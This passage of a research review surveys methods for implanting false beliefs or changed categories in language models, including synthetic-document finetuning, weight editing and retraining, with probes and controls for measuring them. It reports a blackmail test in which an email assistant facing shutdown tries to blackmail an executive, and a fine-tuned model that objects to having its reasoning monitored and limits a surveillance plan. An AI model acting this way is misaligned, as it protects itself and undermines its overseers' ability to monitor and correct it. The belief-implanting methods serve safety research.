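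| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

In most experiments, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model from Meta. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, which edits a model's knowledge by directly changing selected weights.

The first part of belief depth is generality. In some tasks, the model did practical work, such as writing a baking recipe for a web page. In others, it answered questions about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial kitchens, or made rough numerical estimates, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one. Both SDF and prompting did well on these tasks, although less so on the practical ones when the fact was egregious.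 SDF models that had read only English documents also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It needs short statements that link a subject to an object, and a universe context doesn't break up neatly into these. When the experimenters shortened "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment" to "the amendment", the model couldn't connect one edit with the next, but longer phrases blurred the representation being edited. Making many more edits per claim didn't consistently improve the results.

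### Challenge and longer reasoning

SDF and prompting differed on robustness, the second part of belief depth. In one test, the model was told "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it debated Claude for four turns. Models that had the fact only in their prompt often gave it up. The SDF models mostly kept it, except when it was egregious, and often argued back with details from the universe context.

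The SDF models also stuck to the implanted fact when a false answer would cause harm. Slocum and colleagues compared them with the original model, told to pretend the fact was true. The original model pretended well in harmless conversations, but in the harmful scenarios it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did, at least for subtle facts and past events. Raising the stakes could therefore help an experimenter distinguish role-play from belief. The SDF models may still have been trying to avoid harm but misjudged what would cause it. But this test can't rule out that finetuning weakened their concern about harm.

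The SDF models' belief in the false account dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned the true one, more than it did in response to argument. But the original model was swayed just as easily by a search that returned the false account, so the drop partly reflects how much models rely on search results. An agent with web access could still lose its new ontology partway through a test.

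Longer reasoning did little to weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think aloud for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to use an exact number of tokens. None of these methods consistently reduced belief up to 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model mostly repeated itself. The model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F.

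One explanation is that training in reasoning gives models little reward for questioning what they already believe. If so, future training could change this. The two egregious facts in this test were about baking and comments in computer code, so the test didn't show how long a model would keep believing a false law of physics while reasoning about it at length.

Labelling the documents as false also had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that somebody had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. In another version, they added a note explaining which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but made little or no difference to belief in the others, although the model easily recognised the documents as false when asked.

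A model trained on conversations that instructed it to treat a false account as true didn't believe the account afterwards. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary beliefs. Introducing an ontology through role-play may therefore change a model's beliefs less than putting it in textbooks, even textbooks marked as false.

### Looking for the belief inside the network

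The third part of belief depth concerns the network's activations. Researchers train a standard truth probe to separate true statements from false ones on ordinary subjects, then apply it to the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 statements that put things into categories, such as one calling a Colombian airline a company. Except with the most egregious implanted claims, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact it had replaced as false.

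However, a standard truth probe gave similar results for prompting, even though the prompted beliefs collapsed under challenge. The probe is therefore not enough for a manipulation check.

Adversarial probes are a harder test. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and included 20 subjects about which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. The implanted true facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognising subjects from synthetic documents. The probes still detected most of the false facts, missing only the most plausible ones: all those about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

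The probe's ability to detect implanted facts doesn't mean that the model disbelieves them. The probe partly picked up on a contrast between the normal and the surprising, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. More worryingly, the probe also drew on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts a little like thought experiments.

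### A law of gravity that the model uses and rejects

These measures can give conflicting results for a single belief, as they did for the false inverse-cube law of gravity. Doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force between them to a quarter under the real inverse-square law, but to an eighth under the false one. The trained model used the false law when it solved physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues gave it a passage that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false.

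The critique prompt encourages this answer by saying that the text contains an error. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same prompt rarely led the model to identify the more plausible false facts. Belief in the egregious facts was also low in another test, which showed the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely to be real.

A better explanation is that the model had learned both laws and the task affected which one it used. The 40,000 synthetic documents were few compared with all the physics in its pretraining data, where almost everything about planets, tides and satellites fits an inverse-square law. A physics exercise needs only the formula, but a request for criticism may bring in other physics the model learned, which conflicts with an inverse-cube law. Under that law, for example, a slight nudge to a planet in a circular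 orbit would send it spiralling towards the sun or away from it.

An ontology shift would usually conflict with even more of a model's knowledge than a changed exponent does. The farm agent might use the new categories to answer questions about the textbooks, then return to its old idea of pain when deciding which calf to treat. A manipulation check should therefore use the same kind of task as the conflict case. If the agent reasons about a treatment plan before acting, the check should make it reason about a similar plan, with the same freedom to find fault.

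### One model for any false fact

SDF needs a new training run for each fact. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this with a method they call prompt-conditioned SDF. They trained one model on documents about many false facts, and the prompt before each document had a marked field stating that document's fact. They then filled the field with a fact that wasn't in the training data and used the model as an ordinary chat assistant.

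The training data also included some true facts, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the field as a sign that a fact was false, and ordinary requests with the field empty or irrelevant. The measure of success was the belief rate, the share of responses that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the task easier. On claims from two public datasets, the belief rate was lower but followed the same trend.

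The new method came close to ordinary SDF when the model had to work out consequences or make rough estimates, except about events after its training data ended. It held up less well under challenge. Ordinary SDF did better in every class on questions that assumed the real facts. When a user twice told a model trained with the new method that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, the model maintained it in only 47% of conversations.

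Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the prompt. This raised the figure to 55%, but they point out that the model may have learned to stop citing the prompt without believing the fact any more deeply. Model size may also be a problem. A 27-billion-parameter model acted on about 90% of the facts, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

To look beyond what the model wrote, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens. This tool uses a linear map, fitted beforehand, to estimate how activations in a middle layer affect the final layer, then converts the result into the words those activations favour. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "mistaken" or "confused", in English or Chinese. Just after reading a false fact in the field, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true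 one. The trained model averaged 0.013 after a false fact and 0.010 after a true one. A model that had learned one false fact through ordinary SDF showed almost no sign of doubt about it (0.006) but still reacted to other false facts (0.32).

This is good evidence that the trained model wasn't silently marking the fact as false, but weaker evidence that the model believed it. Training had also reduced the reaction to false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 words to about 0.3, so the model may have become less inclined to assess what it reads there. Before the reinforcement learning, the reading also didn't predict which facts the model would keep under challenge.

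Sutradhar and Roger also tried writing a goal into the field as if it were a fact, using a test in which an email assistant facing shutdown could blackmail an executive. The 27-billion-parameter model made 11 blackmail attempts in 60 runs without the goal, 23 when the system prompt instructed it to put results before ethics, and 14 when the same goal was stated as a fact about the assistant. In this model, at least, being told that it had a goal had much less effect than being told to pursue it, so documents about an agent's values may not set those values reliably.

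### Damage to the model's sense of reality

Documents about a false world usually describe invented people, companies and substances as real. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on such documents also becomes more likely to treat things the documents never mention as real. The researchers call this reality drift. They measure it by asking the model whether something is real or fictional, starting its answer with "It is", and recording the probability that the next word is "real". After SDF meant to install unrelated behaviours in Qwen3-14B, the average probability rose from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter.

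Sutradhar and Roger applied the same test to their models. They subtracted the average probability for invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, from the average for real ones. The original model scored 0.938, where 1 is perfect discrimination. Ordinary SDF on a single fact reduced this to 0.620, and prompt-conditioned SDF reduced it to 0.842. Both kinds of model still gave real things high probabilities, so the scores fell because the probabilities for invented things rose.

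Reality drift could confound a manipulation check. If the tank agent reads documents about XYZ and then says that XYZ exists, it may have learned about a new liquid or just become more credulous. To distinguish these, the check should also include questions about invented liquids that the documents never mention.

The damage also affects preferences. Nutter and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of items and measured how decisive the choices were. If a model prefers x to y with probability P, the decisiveness of that preference is

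|2P − 1|

so an even split scores 0 and a completely reliable preference scores 1. In Qwen3-14B, SDF on five false claims reduced the average from 0.65 to 0.31. Put another way, the model had chosen its preferred item 83% of the time and now chose it only 65% of the time. A similar change in the tank agent would lower its referent score by 18 points even if its goal still referred to H₂O. A control model could reveal this, but only if its own documents did as much damage, so they should invent about as many things and contradict about as much of what the model knows.

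Nutter and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual shortcut of applying SDF to a finished chat model. The more faithful method is to train the base model on the documents and then repeat all the post-training, which is expensive. They propose an alternative called grafting. It trains the base model on the documents, records the change in its weights, Δ, and adds that change to the existing chat model:

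grafted weights = chat model's weights + Δ

On the same five claims, the grafted models believed the false facts slightly less (82 out of 100, compared with 93) but kept a decisiveness of 0.60. Weaker belief doesn't explain the difference, because when Nutter and colleagues stopped ordinary SDF early, at about the same level of belief as the grafted models, decisiveness had already fallen to 0.33. Grafting looks like the better starting point for experiments on values, though it would still need a control.

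The model may also become preoccupied with its new subject, a less visible side effect. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow finetuning leaves strong traces in a model's activations, which researchers can detect while the model reads the first few words of random text. Slocum and colleagues found such traces after SDF and reduced them by mixing ordinary text into the training data. An agent might treat the distressed calf because the textbooks made it preoccupied with distress, so the control model's documents should discuss distress just as often.

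### New beliefs in old categories

Hardly any of the 24 facts would change a model's ontology. The Kansas story reverses the result of a vote. Another fact gives New Zealand a third main island, which is only one more member of a familiar kind. Even the inverse-cube law keeps force, mass and distance, and changes only how they are related. The closest to an ontology shift is the claim that sums such as 2 + 2 have different answers in different places. That would turn a sum from a fixed fact into a relation between numbers and places, much as Newton turned weight into a relation between bodies.

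Slocum and colleagues put this claim in the egregious class, where SDF is weakest. Most claims in that class have nothing to do with new categories. They include the claims that honeybees fly at over 80 miles an hour and that the Berlin Wall was not built until late 1989. All of them contradict much of what the model knows. For most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the false facts were implanted. SDF will probably be less effective at inducing an ontology shift for the same reason, but no result here shows that new categories are harder to implant than equally implausible claims that use existing ones. An experimenter could test this by comparing the two kinds of claim at matched prior probabilities.

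The measures of belief depth would also need adapting, because they test whether a model accepts a claim. The farm agent might accept every sentence in its textbooks and still predict animals' behaviour using its old concept of pain. To test generality, an experimenter could give it records of unfamiliar animals, written without the textbooks' terms, and check whether its predictions separate damage signals from distress. To test robustness, the experimenter could ask it to defend those predictions against a vet who still talks only of "pain". A probe of the network's internals would have to detect the distinction itself, since a truth probe can show only that the model represents a sentence about the distinction as true.

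Slocum and colleagues' results suggest choosing a shift that the model finds fairly plausible to begin with. The split in the concept of pain may qualify, since medical writing describes patients who feel pain without injury and others who notice an injury but aren't distressed by it. But a model that has read this literature may already have both categories, so the textbooks would cause no shift. Before writing the documents, the experimenter should therefore measure how plausible the model finds the new account and how far it already uses the new categories.

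## Editing single facts that a value depends on

Unlike SDF, knowledge editing tries to change one fact directly, often by altering selected weights. This could suit an experiment on values, because an agent's choices depend on particular facts. If an agent that cares about animals learned that crabs can feel distress, it should treat crabs differently, and an experimenter could trace that change from belief to action. In practice, many edits fail to change even the beliefs that follow directly from the edited fact.

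### Finding and rewriting a fact

Many editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is located in) and an object (Seattle). To find where GPT-2 XL recalled such facts, the researchers ran it three times on each sentence. In the first run, they recorded its activations. In the second, they added noise to the words naming the subject, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation from the first run. If the right answer became more likely again, that activation had helped the model recall the fact.

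Over 1,000 sentences, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward module, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring the output of attention, which moves information between tokens, recovered only 1.6 points at the same token.

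Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward module as a lookup table. A weight matrix W takes in a vector called a key, which represents the subject, and returns a vector called a value, which represents what the model knows about it. (This "value" has nothing to do with what an agent cares about.) To edit a fact, ROME averages the model's activations on short texts ending in the subject's name to get the key k\*, then searches for a vector v\* that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

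Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. The formula removes this difference for k\* while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, so that the outputs for the keys the model uses most change least.

ROME is a poor tool for ontology shifts because it is designed to preserve the model's representation of what the subject is. When it searches for v\*, it penalises changes in how the model completes the phrase "[subject] is a". An edit can therefore give crabs a new property, but the penalty discourages moving them to a new category.

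Large numbers of edits can damage a model's other knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, limit the damage by restricting the directions in which the weights may change. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use. A projection matrix P then removes every other part of the proposed change Δ, so that

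(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edited matrix returns the same outputs as before for all the preserved facts. After 2,000 successive edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9%, compared with 64.4% for ROME. Its score for leaving neighbouring facts alone was 67.9%, compared with 49.4% for ROME and 89.5% before any editing, so it still did considerable damage.

AlphaEdit may also preserve beliefs that should change. If the 100,000 facts include some that would be false in a world where crabs feel distress, the projection preserves those too. This may have contributed to AlphaEdit's poor results in Slocum and colleagues' comparison with SDF.

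### How far an edit spreads

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model's other beliefs change when they should after an edit. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince an extra brother. The model should then name Prince as that man's sibling, include the new brother when asked what Prince's siblings do for a living, and give the same answers when the question uses Prince's full name or calls him the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should also still name his real sister and his mother.

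Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that the model could repeat and questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Methods that change weights still averaged only 38–66% accuracy. Questions that just used another name for the subject raised the average, because models nearly always passed them. ROME scored 5.5% with GPT-J on logical consequences for well-known subjects. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

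In at least 68% of the cases Cohen and colleagues examined where an edit failed to spread, the model declined to answer or produced something other than its old answer. An agent that behaves oddly after an edit may therefore be confused about the facts.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to teach GPT-J facts such as that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. The model gave the new answer to 79.7% of reworded questions about the edited fact. On two-step questions, accuracy was 28.3% when the edited fact was the first step, but only 3.9% when it was the second, as in asking which country has the world's tallest building. The researchers argue that in the second case the model identifies the building only after its computation has passed the layer that holds the edit. Copying the edit into six layers raised average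 accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%, but badly damaged neighbouring facts and the fluency of the model's writing.

The edited model may also still store the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of weights whose removal would undo many different edits. Removing 4.5–15.3% of the weights in an edited layer restored the model's preference for the original answer in 68–82% of edits not used to choose the set. They conclude that ROME and its successor MEMIT suppress old knowledge without overwriting it, which they think explains why edits fail to spread. An agent edited this way might say that crabs feel distress but still use the old belief when planning.

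Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably improve an edited model's answers. *EngramEdit* (2026) compared eight editing methods on 3,000 questions that needed two to four steps. The paper's own method stores new facts in a memory that particular word sequences activate. Step-by-step reasoning substantially improved its results, probably because the intermediate steps contained those words, but made three other methods less accurate.

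High scores can also mislead. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that in 1,852 cases from a similar set of questions, the edited answer was also the final answer, so a model could pass by repeating it. RippleEdits was still in use in 2026, but *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that RippleEdits scores cover only edits that pass an initial check, so two methods may be tested on different edits.

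### Nobody may know what should follow

All these tests assume that someone knows which beliefs an edit should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often no one does. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers disagree about how to choose between such possibilities. The right conclusion also depends on background beliefs, so two rational agents can respond differently to the same evidence. An edit also lacks a source or context that would help the model judge how seriously to take it.

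An agent that learns that crabs can feel distress might reasonably conclude that lobsters and shrimp can too, or that crabs are unusual. It might also keep boiling crabs alive because it believes they die too quickly to feel anything. None of these responses would show that its values had changed.

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem by building an artificial world in which they could calculate the right answer. They trained a small language model on 204 million tokens about this world, where, for example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation. They then fitted a statistical model to the same text to get the ideal probabilities. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a second question, the language model always learned the edited fact but answered the second question correctly only 1% of the time. Larger models may do better, because the language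 model was tiny by current standards, with 83 million parameters, and its probabilities were incoherent even before editing.

In the crab example, an experimenter could ask the unedited model what it would believe and do if crabs could feel distress, and use its answers as the standard for the edited model. This accounts for the model's own background beliefs, provided that it reasons well about hypothetical cases. The test cases could also state details such as how long a crab survives in boiling water, which would leave fewer reasonable responses.

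Hase and colleagues add that the most radical changes are the hardest to score, because nobody can list everything that would follow if, for example, the moon were made of cheese. The consequences of an ontology shift may be just as hard to list, so designers have even more reason to specify the intended referent in advance.

### From a fact about crabs to an action

Suppose an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen has been trained to avoid causing animals distress. Giving it the belief that crabs can feel distress is a useful edit only if the model doesn't already believe this. Some models may not. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that three small chat models rated the minds of non-human animals at 4.04 out of 10 on average, while people rated them at 6.25. If the model already holds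 the belief, the experimenter can remove it instead and look for the opposite changes.

The new fact has to pass through several links before it affects what the agent does:

| Link | Test | If only this test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Reword the claim and use other names for crabs | The edit is tied to particular words |
| Inference | Predict whether a crab will abandon a good shelter after repeated shocks | The model can't combine the fact with others |
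| Moral judgement | Compare boiling a crab alive with stunning it first, and give reasons | The model doesn't apply its concern about distress to crabs |
| Plan | Plan the evening's cooking when stunning is available but costs extra | The model doesn't use the fact unless asked |
| Action | Order the equipment and run the kitchen | The agent doesn't follow its own plan |

If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the agent would act on the edit in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An experimenter who skipped the intermediate tests might mistake this low rate for a lack of concern about crabs.

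The inference test shouldn't mention distress, or the model could pass by repeating the edited fact. It should also sometimes identify the animals only as "tonight's special", since ROME did poorly with indirect descriptions.

The moral judgement test has to examine the model's reasons, because a cook might stun a crab only to improve the meat. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly separates recommendations based on animal welfare from those based on ordinary practical considerations. The test also needs a control model with an edit on an unrelated subject, because *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding emotional but irrelevant material could shift models' moral judgements by 30% or more.

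An agent may not act on a fact it learns too late. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) edited agents' written reasoning after they had finished planning whether to move a file. Switching the file's stated status between locked and unlocked changed whether the agent moved it in only one pair of cases. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but kept the old conclusion not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The kitchen agent should therefore receive the edit before it starts planning, and no old plan should remain in its memory.

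### New advice from an old value

If the agent starts stunning crabs, the change may be instrumental, meaning that the same value leads to different actions because the facts are different. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that kept written memories of what they had learned in a simulated world. One goal was to build many towers, and the agents could get extra blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it. When researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals stayed the same. The agent had lost a means to one of its goals, so its behaviour changed with its knowledge, though this was a single agent and the researchers edited its notes, not its weights.

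For the kitchen agent, a simple model separates the two kinds of change. The most the agent will pay to stun a crab is

maximum payment = p × w

where p is the probability that the crab would otherwise feel distress, and w is what the agent would pay to prevent distress it was certain about. If w is $10 and the edit raises p from 0.2 to 0.9, the agent will pay up to $9 instead of $2. But it would also pay $9 if p stayed at 0.2 and w rose to $45. The experimenter can distinguish these by offering the agent a case in which distress is certain, before and after the edit. If the change is purely instrumental, the agent will pay the same both times.

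Other editing experiments have changed moral judgements directly. *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) edited GPT-2 XL so that, for example, cheating on an exam would illustrate "creativity" instead of "dishonesty". The editing method ROME scored 1.0 on the edited sentences but only 0.27 when the researchers reworded the action, so the new judgement was mostly tied to one phrase. Edits can also spread too far. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that a single edit to an agent's behaviour or judgement could change how accurately it judged other moral scenarios.

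A model edited to believe that boiling crabs alive is wrong would make a useful comparison with one edited to believe that crabs can feel distress. Both might pay to have the crabs stunned first. If the experimenter then says that the crabs are already under a reliable anaesthetic, the model edited to believe in crab distress should stop paying, but the other may continue because its judgement never depended on distress.

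An intervention on a belief may also disturb values. Kim and colleagues added a vector to their models' activations that made them more likely to claim to be conscious. This raised the average rating of animals' minds from 4.04 to 7.54, but it also changed the models' answers to survey questions about religion, morality and hope. Editing one fact about crabs is a much narrower change, but the experimenter should still check for such effects. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that fine-tuning on animal-welfare text changed a model's stance when the text asserted a position, but not when it only described a scene. If the fact about crabs is introduced through a prompt or training text, the text should therefore assert that crabs feel distress without asserting that boiling them is wrong.

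Even if every link works, the result does little to decide between the two main views. The agent already had the categories "crab" and "distress", and the edit only connected them. Supporters of both views therefore expect the agent to start protecting crabs.

The crab edit is more useful for choosing agents to test later. An agent that can't act on a simple new fact about crabs probably won't act on a new set of categories, so its failure after an ontology shift would be hard to interpret. If an agent passes, the experimenter could put a fresh copy through an ontology shift and use the original's success rate on the crab edit as a rough guide to how well the agent acts on new information when its categories stay the same.

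## Retraining on text that redescribes valued things

The crab edit leaves an agent's categories unchanged, and changing them would probably take a large body of text. An experimenter could continue pretraining a model on documents that describe animals only as organisms that detect damage and avoid it, people only as bodies whose nerves turn signals into movement, or promises only as sounds that change what a listener expects. These descriptions can all be true. The experimenter would then test whether the model still protects the animals, the people, or the listener who relied on the promise.

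No published study appears to have retrained a model on text that redescribes valued things, whether reductive text or eliminativist text, which would deny that pain or promises exist. In the nearest experiments, researchers trained models on outdated names, claims about the models themselves, loaded vocabulary, or documents about animals and nature. Several of these experiments probably changed the model's persona, and a persona change is also the main rival explanation for any result of a redescription experiment.

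### Four versions of the same textbook

Suppose the experimenter makes four copies of the farm agent, which relieves animals' pain, and retrains each on a different corpus:

| Corpus | Example sentence |
|---|---|
| Reductive | Damage to the hoof set off an avoidance state, and the organism stopped loading that limb. |
| Ordinary words | The calf's hoof hurt, and she stopped putting weight on it. |
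| Neutral subject | Damage to the seal set off a shutdown state, and the pump stopped drawing from that line. |
| Affirming | Damage to the hoof set off an avoidance state, which is what pain is, and relieving it matters as much as ever. |

If the agent trained on text about pumps also neglects the calves, the detached style is probably the cause. If the reductive and ordinary-words agents both neglect them, the cause may be reading so much about animals in text that expresses no concern for them. If only the reductive agent stops protecting them, that would be some evidence for the fragility view, but the reductive text might also have implied that animals don't matter. The affirming corpus removes that implication, so it would be much stronger evidence if the affirming agent stopped protecting them too. If the affirming agent keeps protecting animals, the result is harder to interpret,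 because the corpus may have taught it the value again.

The ordinary-words corpus has to be as unemotional as the reductive one. *Assert, don't describe* fine-tuned small models on matched sets of 100 short passages about animals and scored how strongly each model preferred answers that favoured animal welfare. In one pair, the emotional passage described a frightened, trembling animal with soft cries, and the unemotional passage described a motionless animal with audible vocalisations. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.77 before training, 0.66 after the emotional passages and 0.49 after the unemotional ones. The difference was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model and could have been chance. Unemotional prose may therefore weaken a model's concern for animals without giving it any new categories. The paired passages also differed in their facts, since a trembling animal isn't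 motionless, and the redescription corpora should avoid this.

One language model should write all four corpora, because the choice of writer can affect the results. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) had Gemini, Claude and Grok write documents promoting compassion to animals from the same templates. Training on Gemini's documents produced a score of 46.7% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 38.4% for Claude's and 37.3% for Grok's.

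Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) used a different kind of control in *When AI Says It Feels*. They used reinforcement learning to make five small models express feelings, then trained matching copies with the reward reversed, so that general damage from the extra training would roughly cancel out when the two were compared. The equivalent here would be a corpus that describes animals in richer mental terms than usual. If the two agents differed, we couldn't tell which corpus was responsible, so the ordinary-words corpus would still be necessary.

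The experimenter could measure the outcome by adapting *HarvestBench* (2026), which tests whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals. Models that reasoned before acting spared more animals when their instructions told them to act morally but didn't define "morally". A retrained agent could receive the same instruction. If it no longer spared animals but still refused to steal a neighbour's corn, it would seem to have stopped treating the killing of animals as a moral matter.

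### Archaic bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a species of bird and the Assistant gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for example by citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In a similar experiment, a model trained on the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s.

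Betley and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(behaviour | examples) ∝ P(examples | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

A modern assistant would hardly ever give only archaic bird names, so the training examples are far more probable if the Assistant has a 19th-century persona. They are just as probable if it has that persona only when naming birds. But the model's pretraining data included many 19th-century speakers and, presumably, no one who sounded like one only when discussing birds, so the general persona has the higher prior probability. Betley and colleagues present this explanation as speculation after the fact, and say they can't predict how a model will generalise from a new dataset.

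Of the four possible changes (in belief, ontology, persona or values), a change of persona best fits the model trained on old bird names. Betley and colleagues use "persona" to mean a set of behaviours united by the assumption that it is the 19th century, rather than one coherent character, so a false belief about the date would look much the same. The model's categories probably stayed as they were, because an old name for a species refers to the same birds. A new persona can bring new values. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, it adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

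The same reasoning applies to the reductive corpus. Pretraining data must contain text by many detached writers, such as people who write laboratory reports and meat-processing manuals. The easiest way for a model to predict reductive text may be to imitate one of them. If the Assistant then picks up the writer's detachment, the farm agent could neglect a calf even though its concept of pain is unchanged. The problem could be worse if the text describes people, since a model may associate such descriptions with writers who wished people harm.

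### Models that claim to be conscious

*Consciousness Cluster* (Chua et al., 2026) came closer to moving something from one category to another. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it claimed to be conscious and to have feelings, while still calling itself an AI, and then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. After fine-tuning, the model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to having its reasoning monitored, and said that AIs deserve moral consideration. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the surveillance. It stayed helpful, even on tasks it said conflicted with its preferences, and acted on those preferences only when invited to.

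The controls rule out some simple explanations. A model trained to say it was running on a toaster behaved much like the original, so learning an odd claim about itself was not enough to produce the effects. Chua and colleagues trained another control to deny being conscious in equally short answers, and another to claim to be a conscious human. The model that claimed to be human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, which counts against the idea that the latter was only imitating people. The effects were weaker in two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

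A system prompt telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious moved its preferences in the same directions as fine-tuning did, but much further. Since a prompt changes no weights, the model must already have associated consciousness with these preferences. Role-play is therefore a serious possibility, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) later put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt. The model then averaged 27.4% on the tests of new preferences, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%. It averaged 82.3% when told to act conscious, so a prompt that assigns a persona can greatly overstate the effect of training.

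One commenter suggested that fine-tuning had not changed the model's moral views. When asked in general terms what would be good or bad for a conscious AI, the original GPT-4.1 gave ratings that correlated at 0.77 with the results for the fine-tuned model. The commenter called this a low-effort check, with one prompt and one answer. If the result holds up, the model changed one belief, that it is conscious, and applied its old values to itself. This is roughly what the robustness view predicts. The developers might still be unhappy with it, because they probably never meant the model's concern for conscious beings to include the model.

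Kim and colleagues found signs that safety training affects which things a model attributes minds to. To approximate a model without this training, they removed the direction in its activations linked to refusing unsafe requests. This raised the model's average rating of animals' minds by 1.55 points out of 10 and of technological devices' minds by 1.78, but did not significantly change its rating of human minds. They conclude that training models to deny having minds has also led them to attribute less mind to other non-human things. This looks more like a shifted category boundary than anything in the bird-name experiment. But the ratings may have risen simply because a model that has lost its tendency to refuse agrees more readily, and the experiments did not test how the models treated animals.

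### Accurate facts in loaded vocabulary

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, answered in dry academic prose with either a right-wing or a left-wing slant. The answers were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians. The models' views shifted in the same direction as the slant on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation.

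The food-safety experiment comes closest to a redescription. It used accurate answers to 100 questions, rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine to frame food as clean or contaminated, pure or compromised, without changing the content. After retraining on these answers, the model's score on a scale from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous) rose by 0.48 on health, 0.24 on science and 0.53 on architecture. Its score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user complained that a 5G tower was causing intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, but the retrained one offered sympathy.

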